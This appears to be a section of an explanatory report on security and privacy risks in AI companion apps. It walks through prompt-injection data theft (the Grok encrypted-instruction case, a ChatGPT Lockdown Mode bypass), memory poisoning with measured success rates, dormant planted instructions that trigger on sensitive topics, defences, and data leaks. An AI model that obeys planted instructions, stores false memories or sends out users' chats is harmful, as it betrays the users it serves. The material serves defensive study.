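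OpenAI had the same difficulty with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in June 2026 to reduce data theft by prompt injection. The setting limits requests to outside servers. ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page inside a chat, and researchers at Check Point found that a preview could open a pop-up window that the limits didn't cover. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), an attacker could use this to steal chat messages, and in the desktop app the victim didn't have to click. The attack could start from a shared chat or a malicious custom chatbot. People publish custom chatbots on ChatGPT much as they publish characters on a companion platform. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

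A companion app that shows replies as plain text, with no links, images or previews, would not have these particular vulnerabilities. Each of those features adds another way private chats could leak, which the developer has to check.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether an app is open to this kind of theft. The three parts are private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison expects the same security hole in any system that combines all three. The table applies the test to Mira as her developer adds features.

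| Mira's features | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only, replies in plain text | Memories, profile and chat history | The character definition and anything Sam pastes | None through the app |
| Chat only, with links and images in replies | The same | The same | A link that Sam clicks, or an image that loads automatically |
| Web access | The same | Also every page she opens | Also the request for a page |
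| Web access and mail | Also Sam's inbox and contacts | Also mail from any sender | Also outgoing mail and perhaps calendar invitations |

Mira had two of the three parts from the beginning, because a good companion needs to remember private details and a stranger wrote her character definition. Displaying images in her replies would complete the trifecta, even without web access. The stranger could then try to collect secrets from everyone who chats with her. No study has tested this on a companion platform, but it needs only what the GitLab attack used.

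Web access supplies two of the three parts, because the tool that fetches a stranger's page also sends requests to the stranger's server. Mail access can supply all three on its own, as the GitHub connection did. Willison had earlier worried mainly about people combining separate tools that each supplied one part.

Sesame promises to ask for approval before its agents send mail. This helps if the user sees and reads the recipient and the full text before agreeing. The promise does not mention calendar events. If an agent can add guests to an event, it could send a private detail to an outside address in the title of an invitation. It is unclear whether Sesame's agents can add guests.

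Willison's test covers only data theft. Even if Mira has no way to send data out, a web page can still make her rude or get her to recommend a product. If the app saves the planted text as a memory, the text can have the same effect in later chats. The test also doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed, which depends on the model and on how hard the attacker tries.

### The Grok case

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI showed the whole sequence working against Grok. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) explains that the user only had to ask Grok to summarise or analyse a web page that the researchers had prepared. Grok followed the instructions on the page and sent the user's data to the researchers' server by including it in the web addresses it opened. The data included the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with everything the user had typed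 in that conversation, which in the demonstration included health information. Grok did not ask for confirmation, and the user saw no warning.

The researchers had encrypted the instructions, so safety filters could not read them until Grok decrypted them with its own code-running tool. Rony Utevsky, Adversa's lead researcher, argues that Grok then trusted the decrypted text because it looked like the output of a program Grok had just run. The app had kept no record that the text came from a stranger's page.

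Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts since June, on a version called Grok 4.5 Fast. Twenty attempts are too few for a precise rate. The failures came from mistakes in the decryption, not from Grok or a filter blocking the request, so they don't show that a defence worked. A success rate near 40% would still be enough for an attacker with a popular page.

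The attack exposed only the conversation in which the user asked for the summary, not other chats or the whole account, according to Smith in *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*. Smith adds that using Grok without opening outside pages did not trigger it. Even one conversation can reveal a lot in a companion app, where people may keep the same chat going for months.

Utevsky told The Register, in *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, that the theft of user data from Grok does not work on Google's Gemini because the code Gemini runs can't reach outside websites. The researchers could still manipulate Gemini by typing a similar encrypted prompt into the chat themselves, which led it to write instructions for an incendiary weapon that its filters normally suppress.

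Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through its bug bounty program. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published its account the next day without the working text. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not respond to The Register. Smith found no public confirmation of a fix by 23 August, and it is unclear whether xAI has fixed the flaw since. xAI had been unreceptive before, closing all of Rehberger's 2024 reports as "Informational".

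Adversa tested Grok's ordinary web chat. Its report does not mention Grok's companion mode, which includes Ani, so the result may not apply to her. The same attack would need a companion that can open web pages, run code and send requests to other servers from within the chat. A simpler companion might resist the encrypted version only because it can't decrypt it, and could still follow the same instructions in plain text.

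### What is on the live web?

Most injections found on public websites are unrelated to stealing chats. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for almost 4,000 telltale phrases and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They checked the matches partly by hand and confirmed 15,387 injections. In the web archive, 9,676 pages contained at least one, or about eight in every million.

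Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to extract data. Nine were requests for a system prompt and four for other secrets. The most common aim was to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense (8,894 injections), followed by stopping them from reusing personal information or copyrighted text (4,093) and finding out whether a visitor was a bot (3,096). Many people who write these injections are therefore defending their sites against automated readers, but a companion that opens a link for its user may still encounter the injections.

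About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor, so Sam could not avoid those by looking at the page first. Injections also tend to persist. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one then. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the web archive, and people posting comments and similar content wrote less than 2%, so the blogger is a likelier source of the one on the recipe page than a reader. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less visited ones, such as the small food blogs Sam shares.

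Google also found few attempts at theft when it searched later versions of the same archive. One was evidently a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues took their snapshot just before the rise in malicious injections that Google measured from November 2025.

Both searches miss a good deal. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and no public search can cover private email. A site can also show the planted text only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Searching for known phrases misses new wording, and would probably have missed Adversa's encrypted page. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections the company had observed on live websites. The counts are best read as a minimum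 for crude, public injections, and are a poor guide to attacks on one chosen person.

### Are there known victims?

EchoLeak, the GitHub and GitLab attacks, the Lockdown Mode bypass and both attacks on Grok were demonstrations by researchers. The data that left the chats belonged to the researchers or to volunteers, and Cyber Security News found no reported abuse of the 2026 Grok flaw. Alibaba Cloud sent its instructions to real customers, but apparently without result. The published cases show that a web page, an image or an email can carry private chats out of popular products, but they include no confirmed theft from an unsuspecting user, and none involves a companion app.

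That record is only partly reassuring, because a successful theft would be hard to notice. Sam would see an ordinary answer about noodles, and the evidence would be in the blogger's server records. Adversa advises developers to log every tool request with its complete contents, since otherwise they can't work out later what an agent read before it acted. If Mira's developer logs only the replies, the app's records would not include the web address that carried details of Sam's panic attacks to the blogger.

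## How can a planted memory change later conversations?

A line on a web page normally stops affecting a companion once the page drops out of the context. But if the app saves the line as a memory, it can return months later in a chat where nobody mentions the page. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when an attacker causes an app to store a false fact or an instruction that affects later conversations.

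Suppose the food blogger also sells Stillwater, a herbal tea. The blogger words part of the recipe page so that companion apps will record a preference, and after the chat about noodles Sam's memories include a new entry: "Sam finds Stillwater tea more helpful for anxiety than medication." Sam has never tried the tea. The entry has no effect for five weeks, because Sam and Mira talk about soup and Ana's wedding. Then Sam tells Mira about a bad night. The app searches for memories about anxiety and finds the true one about panic attacks and the false one about tea. Mira suggests a cup of Stillwater, saying it has helped before. Sam may notice the mistake, or may assume that the tea came up in an earlier chat.

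The blogger did not need to know anything about Sam, only to guess that some readers would eventually talk to a companion about anxiety.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into three stages. They write M for the memories the app already holds and U for the user's input, which includes any outside material that comes with it, such as a web page. A function W decides what to save, and the app adds the result to the store:

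M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later conversation the user writes something new, U′. A function R selects memories from the updated store, and the model, G, uses them to write the reply y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The recipe page is part of U in the first equation, but it has gone by the second, where only the saved entry remains. In Sam's case, W saved the sentence about tea, R returned it when Sam mentioned the bad night, and G used it. The attack fails if any one of these steps fails, so its overall chance of success is a product:

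P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Apps save memories in two main ways. In some, such as ChatGPT, the chat model saves them itself by calling a memory tool during the conversation, so an attacker has to manipulate only that model. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and extracts facts, which seems closer to how Tolan works. Planted text is then saved only if the chat model includes it in its reply and the extractor keeps it. But the extractor often runs after the conversation, when defences that act only during the chat no longer apply.

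*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes an agent save something to memory. Sometimes text in the context explicitly tells the agent to remember something. Sometimes the system prompt has a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, so a plausible statement can be saved without any command. An agent may also summarise a long conversation to free up space and keep the summary. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a claim in several places, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

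### How often each stage succeeds

Pulipaka and colleagues paired 700 documents with memories they wanted to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, emails, court decisions and computer code. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to affect the assistant's behaviour, for example by inventing a favourite brand, political belief or illness for the user. In the other 200, it was meant to affect the assistant's actions, such as where it sends files.

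The researchers had a language model draft the text around the planted memory, test it on a small stand-in model, and revise it after each failure. They then reused the best version in every document. An attacker could do the same without access to the victim's app or stored memories.

For the later stages, they mixed 400 planted memories with harmless ones and started new conversations without the original documents. Half of these conversations were about a topic related to the planted memory. The table shows percentages for behaviour goals, with retrieval and use measured on related topics.

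| Model | Written by the model itself | Written by a separate program | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 91 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 90 | 83 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 91 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 95 | 85 |

A model can be careful about saving memories but less careful about using them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest planted memories but used them more often than either GPT model. GPT-5.4 saved almost everything but left more than half of it out of its answers.

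Whether a planted memory affected a later conversation depended more on the topic than on the model. In conversations on unrelated topics, the app retrieved only 3% to 8% of planted memories, and even when the researchers supplied the memory themselves, models used it at most 6% of the time. This is why the tea did not come up while Sam was talking about the wedding.

Multiplying the rates for the three stages for GPT-5.4 gives 0.994 × 0.94 × 0.42 ≈ 0.39, or 39%. Pulipaka and colleagues report 41.0% when they combined the stages on one set of examples. The figures differ slightly because the rates in the table come from different sets. Across the five models they tested this way, which did not include DeepSeek, between 41.0% and 73.9% of attacks succeeded at all three stages on related topics, and at most 1% did on unrelated ones. All these models now have successors, which may resist the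 attacks better.

Invented personal facts are especially relevant to companion apps, whose memory is meant to store personal facts. They were the hardest kind of behaviour goal to plant when the model saved memories itself. Once in the context, however, they influenced an average of 40% of conversations on related and unrelated topics combined, about the same share as planted brand preferences. Models often treated an invented illness, religious practice or money problem as real and adjusted their advice to fit it.

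The researchers also repeated some of their successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. These results show that the laboratory findings carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers used only attacks that had already worked.

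When models did not save the planted memory, most answered the user's question without mentioning the attempt. Claude was more likely to warn the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. With a warning like that, Sam would also know not to trust the blogger's next page.

### Why other tests give different rates

Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 59% to 76%, counting only attempts in which the agent had already stored the rule. Across all attempts, including those in which the agent stored nothing, 49% to 63% ended with a redirected decision. The researchers made storage likely by using a task that told the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and by prompting it once more if it saved nothing. In contrast, someone who shares a recipe with a companion has not asked it to adopt a new rule.

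These attacks were hard to spot because in 56% of the cases with a stored rule, the agent chose what the attacker wanted, completed the user's task and did nothing odd. The rules lost only a little of their effect over time. In a separate experiment with Claude Code, four unrelated sessions reduced the share of stored rules that affected a decision from 70% to 60% with one model and from 62.5% to 50% with another.

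Wang and colleagues also planted memories through images. An image on a shop's page contained an instruction to remember to rank one product first. In a new session without the page, the agent ranked that product first in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. A photo shared with a companion could plant a memory in the same way.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a test with 3,240 attack cases. On average, planted instructions reached the memory store 50.46% of the time, but this figure does not measure whether they later changed anything. The rate also differed widely between the two agents tested, which ran on the same model. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stored 34% of the planted instructions, while Hermes, a similar agent whose instructions encourage it to save more, stored 67%.

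Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked email assistants built on five memory systems and four models. Their attack, GhostWriter, arrives as an ordinary-looking email or calendar invitation. Most of these systems keep nearly everything they process, and about 98% of the planted memories were stored. About 60% later changed the assistant's behaviour.

The memory system that best resisted attacks at this last stage stores accounts of how the agent handled earlier tasks. The model treats these accounts as examples, not established facts. Depending on the model, 28% to 63% of attacks worked against this system. But it was by far the worst at resisting ordinary prompt injection, so its design is not a general solution.

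In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which keep standing instructions in text files. Text that the agents read elsewhere rarely led them to rewrite those files, although the researchers tried this only in early exploration. If an attacker's text was already in the files, it could influence both current and later sessions. The researchers suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged than other text. A companion app's memory tool is meant to record passing remarks, so an attacker can probably plant text there more easily.

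The same researchers compare a planted memory to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves malicious code on a website, for instance in a comment, and it runs whenever someone opens the page. They also note that people copy configuration files from strangers and so adopt every instruction in them. Companion users take the same risk when they paste in a backstory or a list of memories from a forum. Because they add the text themselves, an attacker doesn't have to trick the model into saving it.

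### Instructions that wait for a secret

The false memory about tea only biases Mira's advice. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) tested planted memories used to steal information. The attacker emails someone who uses an AI email assistant. The assistant reads the email and saves an instruction, which does nothing until the user brings up money, health, legal trouble, taxes or identity documents. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

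The researchers ran up to 100 harmless conversations between the malicious email and the sensitive message. Even after all 100, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15% to 85% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. These results reflect a capable attacker, because an automated search refined the email for each topic and memory type. The results also varied a good deal with the order of the harmless conversations.

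The delay helps the attacker. An injection that acts at once can steal only what the app already holds, but a planted memory can be used to steal more sensitive information that the user reveals later. Companion users may soon share such information, since many come to talk about their health and relationships.

A stored instruction can also get around defences designed for web pages and emails. Many apps, including Mira's, put memories into the system prompt. As Das and colleagues note, models place a lot of trust in the system prompt, and a filter that checks tool results will not examine an instruction already there.

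The attack needs a way to send data out, such as access to the user's mail. Sam has not connected a mailbox, but a planted memory could still contain an instruction for Mira to put a secret into a web address.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Johann Rehberger demonstrated the basic technique on ChatGPT in 2024, soon after OpenAI gave it a long-term memory. He first showed that outside material, such as a web page, could make ChatGPT save false facts about a user. OpenAI initially treated this behavior as a safety problem, not a security vulnerability. In September he showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed in later conversations to his server, hidden in image requests. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but outside material could still plant memories. Das and colleagues list this attack among several such demonstrations on ChatGPT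 and Gemini.

Companies have since used the technique for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported on websites with buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten message that asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such messages from 31 companies. The blogger's tea would be a cruder version of this technique. A prewritten message reaches the model as the user's own words, so a rule against saving memories from web pages would not stop it.

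### Does a companion's constant recall raise the risk?

Companion apps search their memories all the time, because a companion that never mentions the past is disappointing. A planted memory might therefore have many more chances to affect conversations than it would in an office assistant. No study has tested this on a companion app, but some results from other agents are relevant.

In MPBench, Hermes loads its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model runs a search. Once stored, an instruction influenced a later session 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying these figures by the rates at which each agent stored the instructions gives overall success rates of roughly 43% for Hermes and 6% for OpenClaw. The agents differ in other ways too, so automatic loading may not explain the whole gap.

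Pulipaka and colleagues compared giving the assistant all its memories every time with having a separate model pick out the relevant ones. Giving it all of them made little difference on related topics, where overall success fell by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and rose by 8 for Kimi. On unrelated topics, success rose from at most 1% to at most 5%, so models ignore most irrelevant memories even when they are given all of them.

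But a 5% rate per conversation may add up for someone who chats every day. If each conversation carried an independent 5% chance, the memory would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of affecting at least one of 30 conversations. This is only an illustration, because real conversations are not independent, and a model that ignores a memory once may keep ignoring it.

Related and unrelated topics are also harder to separate in a companion app than in an email assistant. A memory about tea is irrelevant to scheduling a meeting, but Mira's conversations with Sam keep returning to sleep, food, family and worry, and an entry about what calms Sam down is relevant to all of them. The number of memories an app retrieves matters as well. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a similarity search over a store of 40 to 60 entries brought up the planted memory in 3% to 6% of unrelated conversations when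 it returned the top 5 entries, and in 34% to 44% when it returned the top 15.

A false memory could also lead the app to save real ones. If Mira recommends Stillwater and Sam replies that it might be worth another try, the app may save that remark too. The store then contains an entry based on something Sam really said, and it supports the planted one.

Constant recall also helps the user, because each mention is a chance to catch the error. Sam would probably object the third time Mira praised a tea Sam had never drunk. A planted memory that came up only twice a year might last longer. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow people using a real companion app for months.

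### Getting memories out by repeated questions

Someone who has borrowed Sam's phone may want to read the memories rather than change them. Mira's app retrieves only a few memories for each message, so one question will not usually reveal everything. But the borrower can ask about Sam's health, then work, then family, to make the app retrieve different memories each time. If an app stores 60 memories and retrieves 5 at a time, seeing them all takes at least 12 questions, and in practice more, because some memories will come up repeatedly. An app that puts every memory into the context could reveal them all in a single reply.

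An attacker can't normally use a web page to ask a series of questions like this, because the app searches for memories that match the user's message. But if the model has a tool for searching its own memory, as it does in OpenClaw, a planted instruction could make it run several searches before it sends anything out.

Refusing suspicious questions would not help much, since Sam also has good reason to ask what Mira remembers about work. An app could require a password or fingerprint before it discusses entries that the user has marked as private. It should also keep each user's memories in a separate store and enforce that separation in code. If users shared a store, a stranger could keep asking about different subjects until the app revealed someone else's secrets.

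### Defences at the point of saving

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save a memory just because a document says to. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a short warning of this kind to the system prompt, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the planted behaviour memories. With a longer warning, which an automated search had improved over many rounds, none of the six models saved more than 6.2%.

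The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, which is revised with knowledge of the defence. Against the longer warning, the attack's success rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6 and from 1.2% to 15.2% on GPT-5.5. Claude and Gemini still saved nothing. The researchers also combined the short warning with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. With this combination, even the adaptive attack succeeded only about 3% of the time on Kimi, but DeepSeek still saved more than half of the planted memories. A developer would therefore need to test a defence on the exact model the app uses and retest it after changing models.

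Neither warning stopped models from saving things that users directly asked them to save. But companions also save many things nobody asks them to remember, and the tests did not measure whether the warnings would interfere with that.

Filters that look for injected commands can miss planted text that isn't written as a command. Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to detect their planted emails. It caught 85% of those written as commands but only 6% of those that politely described a false fact or made a request. A second detector, trained for the job, caught none of either kind. In MPBench, the best detector found 84% of attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation and 42.5% of those without, and adapting it to memory attacks did not help. A sentence about which tea someone likes looks the same whether it is true or false, so a filter would need information about its source to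 tell the difference.

Torres and colleagues built a defence in which a model scores each entry before the app saves it, based on who supplied it, whether anyone can verify it and whether it could redirect the agent's behaviour. A model checks the entry again when the app retrieves it. With the strictest settings, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the assistant's behaviour on three of the four models, and about 20% did on the fourth, a small Llama model. The assistants remained nearly as useful as before. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks, though, so Kimi's result is a reason for caution.

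Das and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks to test fixed rules about what an app may store or send. The table shows the attacks' success rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless conversations. The ranges cover the types of memory each rule applies to.

| Rule | Attack success | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80–100% | Nothing |
| Save only what the user wrote | 5–10% | Memory of the assistant's own words |
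| Save nothing more in a session once the assistant has read outside material | 0–5% | Anything the user mentions later in that session |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | Details in longer memories |
| Block sending in any session that contains outside text or memories derived from it | 0% | Replies to an email the assistant has just read |

Each rule would have a different drawback in a companion app. Saving only the user's words would work well against the recipe page, but Mira would forget the stories she has told about her years at sea, which a character with a stable identity needs to remember. This rule also would not stop text that Sam had pasted in from elsewhere. The rule against saving after outside material could make Mira forget that the wedding had moved to July, because Sam mentioned it just after sharing a link. The app could handle such cases by asking Sam to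 confirm the new date before saving it.

Blocking the exits stops the theft, but it does nothing about the tea.

### Can users find and delete a planted memory?

Only Sam knows for certain that Sam has never drunk Stillwater tea, so a memory list that users can read and edit, like the one in Replika's Memory tab, allows a check that no filter can perform. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test user review, correction or deletion, so nobody knows how many planted entries people would notice.

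Users will probably miss some planted memories. A long-time user may have hundreds of entries and not want to read them all. Attackers can also choose wording that blends in. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model rephrase their planted memories to resemble things users might ask, so that they would be easier to retrieve, and some came out as natural first-person requests. Some memories are not on any list. Replika's memory tab shows only part of what its system remembers, and Das and colleagues warn that memory systems based on similarity search may leave no trace that a user can inspect.

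Deleting an entry may not be enough either. The recipe page could still be in the conversation history, and the app might extract the same claim from it again. The app may also have included the claim in a summary or in later entries, such as Sam's remark about giving the tea another try. Full deletion would have to remove the original text and everything the app derived from it.

An app can do this only if it records where each memory came from. Sam could then delete everything from the recipe page in one step. The record would also make the false entry much easier to spot. "Sam finds Stillwater tea more helpful for anxiety than medication" might pass for a forgotten remark, but not if the app showed that it came from a recipe for cold noodles.

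## What has gone wrong in companion apps so far, and who is hurt?

Companion apps have exposed tens of millions of private messages. Where investigators have published a cause, it was an ordinary mistake, such as a server without a password. Developers have also read chats that they told users were private. Neither problem required anyone to mislead a model. Researchers have hardly tested dedicated companion apps for prompt injection, so nobody knows how much it adds to the damage.

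Each problem needs its own remedy. Preventing prompt injection would not protect chats on an unsecured server, and securing the server would not stop the recipe page from steering Mira. Neither would stop a developer from reading what Sam wrote.

### Leaked chats and prompts

The table lists leaks since August 2025. Half come from services that are not dedicated companion apps, but people confided in some of those too.

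| Service | Date | Contents of the leak | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat (companion apps) | August–September 2025 | 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 people | A server with no login |
| Bondu (AI toy) | January 2026 | Over 50,000 children's chat logs | A web portal open to anyone with a Gmail account |
| Chat & Ask AI (general chatbot) | Early 2026 | About 300 million messages from over 25 million people | A misconfigured database |
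| Cuties AI (adult companion site) | March 2026 | 144,000 email addresses, with prompts for adult images | Data breach |
| MyLovely.AI (AI girlfriend site) | April 2026 | 113,000 explicit prompts | Data breach |
| 302.ai (access to many AI models) | October 2026 | Over 144,000 chat logs | An open storage folder |

Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* reports that Chattee and GiMe, which came from the same Hong Kong company, left their Kafka broker open to the internet. Kafka is software that passes data between the parts of a service as it arrives. Because the broker was open, anyone who knew its address could read messages, photos and purchase records without logging in. The exposed messages averaged roughly 107 per person. Heise's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reports that the broker stayed open from late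 August to mid-September, and that both apps have since disappeared from the app stores.

Strangers could access children's conversations and personal details through Bondu's portal until the company closed it, according to *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper around models from several companies, leaked users' private conversations. Enterprise Security Tech reports that many people seemed to use the app as a therapist or a diary, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes users asking it for help with suicide notes. The size of the leak is uncertain. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the researcher who found the leak put it at 300 million messages but checked only a sample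 of about a million. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) cites the security firm CovertLabs, which counted 406 million records from 18 million users.

Strangers could have read chats left on an open server, but that doesn't mean anyone did. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports no confirmed malicious access to 302.ai's files. The Cuties AI data, however, appeared on a public hacking forum. *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026), from the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, gives both March 2025 and March 2026 as the date of the breach. The Cuties AI prompts were requests for pictures, which can be as embarrassing as a conversation but reveal less about the rest of someone's life. At MyLovely.AI, nearly 70,000 of the prompts included the ID of the user who wrote them, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes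 70,000 prompts linked to individual users*.

### Flaws in the apps' own code

Some weaknesses are in the app on the user's phone. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) presents a March audit of companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. Oversecured sells mobile app security scans, so it has an interest in finding problems, but the flaws it describes are specific and familiar.

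One productivity chatbot had its developer's OpenAI access key and a private Google Cloud key in its code. Anyone who installed the app received a copy of that code and could extract both keys. With the OpenAI key, a stranger could use the model at the developer's expense. The Google key gave access to the developer's invoicing system, and would also expose conversations if the developer kept user data in the same cloud project. Oversecured calls that setup common but did not report finding it in this case.

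A companion app with several voices had a flaw that exposed its conversations to other apps on the same phone. Its chat appears in a WebView, a small web browser inside the app. Android lets developers share a screen with other apps, and this developer had shared one that accepted raw web code and ran any scripts in it. An attacker who got a malicious app, such as a game, onto the phone could use it to send the companion app a script, which would run as if it belonged to the chat. The script could read the conversation history, add false messages or display a form asking for personal details. Oversecured withheld the names of the apps because their developers had not fixed the flaws.

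This is code injection, because the phone runs the script exactly as the attacker wrote it and the language model plays no part. A prompt injection, by contrast, may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The developer can also reliably fix the flaw in the chat screen, by closing the screen to other apps or stopping it from running their scripts.

An app that displays a model's output unsafely can combine the two problems. Suppose Mira's app treats her replies as web code instead of plain text. The blogger's hidden line gets the model to include a script in its answer about noodles, and the chat screen runs it. The blogger no longer needs Sam to click a link or Mira to open a second page. The script can read whatever the chat screen can reach, perhaps including months of messages no longer in the model's context. A developer can prevent this by treating the model's reply as untrusted text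 and displaying any code in it as ordinary characters.

The two can also combine in the opposite order. A malicious app on Sam's phone uses a script to insert a false message into the chat. If Mira's app then sends the chat history on the phone back to the model, the model receives the false message as something Sam or Mira wrote, much like the forged histories that Kaya and colleagues tested on website chatbots. Oversecured did not report finding either combination in a real app.

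### Developers and buyers

The companion site Seewa AI told users that "What happens between you and your companion stays between you". In June 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* that Seewa's only developer, Noé Campo, could read every conversation and see every photo. The site also falsely claimed to encrypt all conversations. Seewa had nearly 400 users and about 5,000 messages. Its software had labelled about a third of the uploaded photos "intimate".

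Even encryption might not have kept Campo out. A developer can encrypt messages on their way to the server and on its disks, and still hold the keys. The model needs readable text to write a reply, so unless it runs on the user's phone, the messages normally exist in readable form on a server.

Campo is not unusual. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau about reading many users' chats and finding them disturbing. The platform had 100,000 users by Luong's count and now belongs to an undisclosed buyer. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, reviews flagged conversations with his wife. Some of this reading protects people and is much easier to defend than telling users that nobody will look. Software can flag a chat that may involve child abuse, but a person often has to decide what to do about it.

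Larger companies are usually more candid, at least in their legal documents. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) reviewed the privacy policies of 27 companion apps. Nineteen stated that the company collects users' interactions with companions, and nine stated that it trains models on what users provide. Eleven apps warned users against putting personal information in their chats, at least if they did not consent to its use. Tolan, which calls its companions friends, forbids users to submit personal data. Sam could hardly follow that rule and still have the kind of conversation the app is meant for.

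Police and courts may want the logs too. The forensic study *Ex Machina* (2026) examined popular companion apps because investigators had no clear methods for handling such evidence in real cases.

A company can also sell its logs. Character.AI entered bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the original terms covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The terms also included IP addresses, location data and the risk scores the company had assigned to some users, and they placed no limits on what the buyer could do with the data. Forty-two attorneys general objected. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reported that a newly formed company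 called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.AI now says that the sale excludes under-18s' accounts and data, while adults' chat histories will go to the buyer if the court approves.

Character.AI's own chatbot told users it was a "safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission, according to a Justice Department filing quoted in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The chatbot can't keep that promise, because the model has no control over what the company does with its database. In November 2026, two characters on the platform, one playing Oscar Wilde, also falsely claimed to be human when Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked them.

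### Planted text in the logs

A log can contain more than Sam sees on the screen. To find out why Mira gave a bad answer, a developer needs the whole context, including the memories the app retrieved and the pages it fetched. The log of the noodle conversation would then mention Sam's panic attacks and include the blogger's hidden line. Recording every tool request in full, as Adversa advises, also makes the log more valuable to a thief.

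Any tool that later analyses the log will also process the hidden line. Campo's site has a moderation tool that flags suspicious chats and an automated system that emails users after several days of silence. Each email is based on the user's last conversation. One sample reads "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" If a language model does either job, the old chat becomes untrusted text in a new context.

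A planted line could then get the moderation model to pass a conversation it should have flagged, or get the email system to include a link, which the user would see in a message from the companion. An AI tool that answers staff questions about everyone's chats would be a more serious target, because a line in one conversation might make it reveal other conversations.

Staff who read logs in a web browser face a different risk. If their log viewer treats chat messages as web code, a script that someone typed to a companion could run in a staff member's browser, with that person's access to the database. The possibility of all these attacks is inferred from how such tools work. The Bureau did not report any of them, or say whether Campo's tools use a language model.

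### Direct evidence of prompt injection

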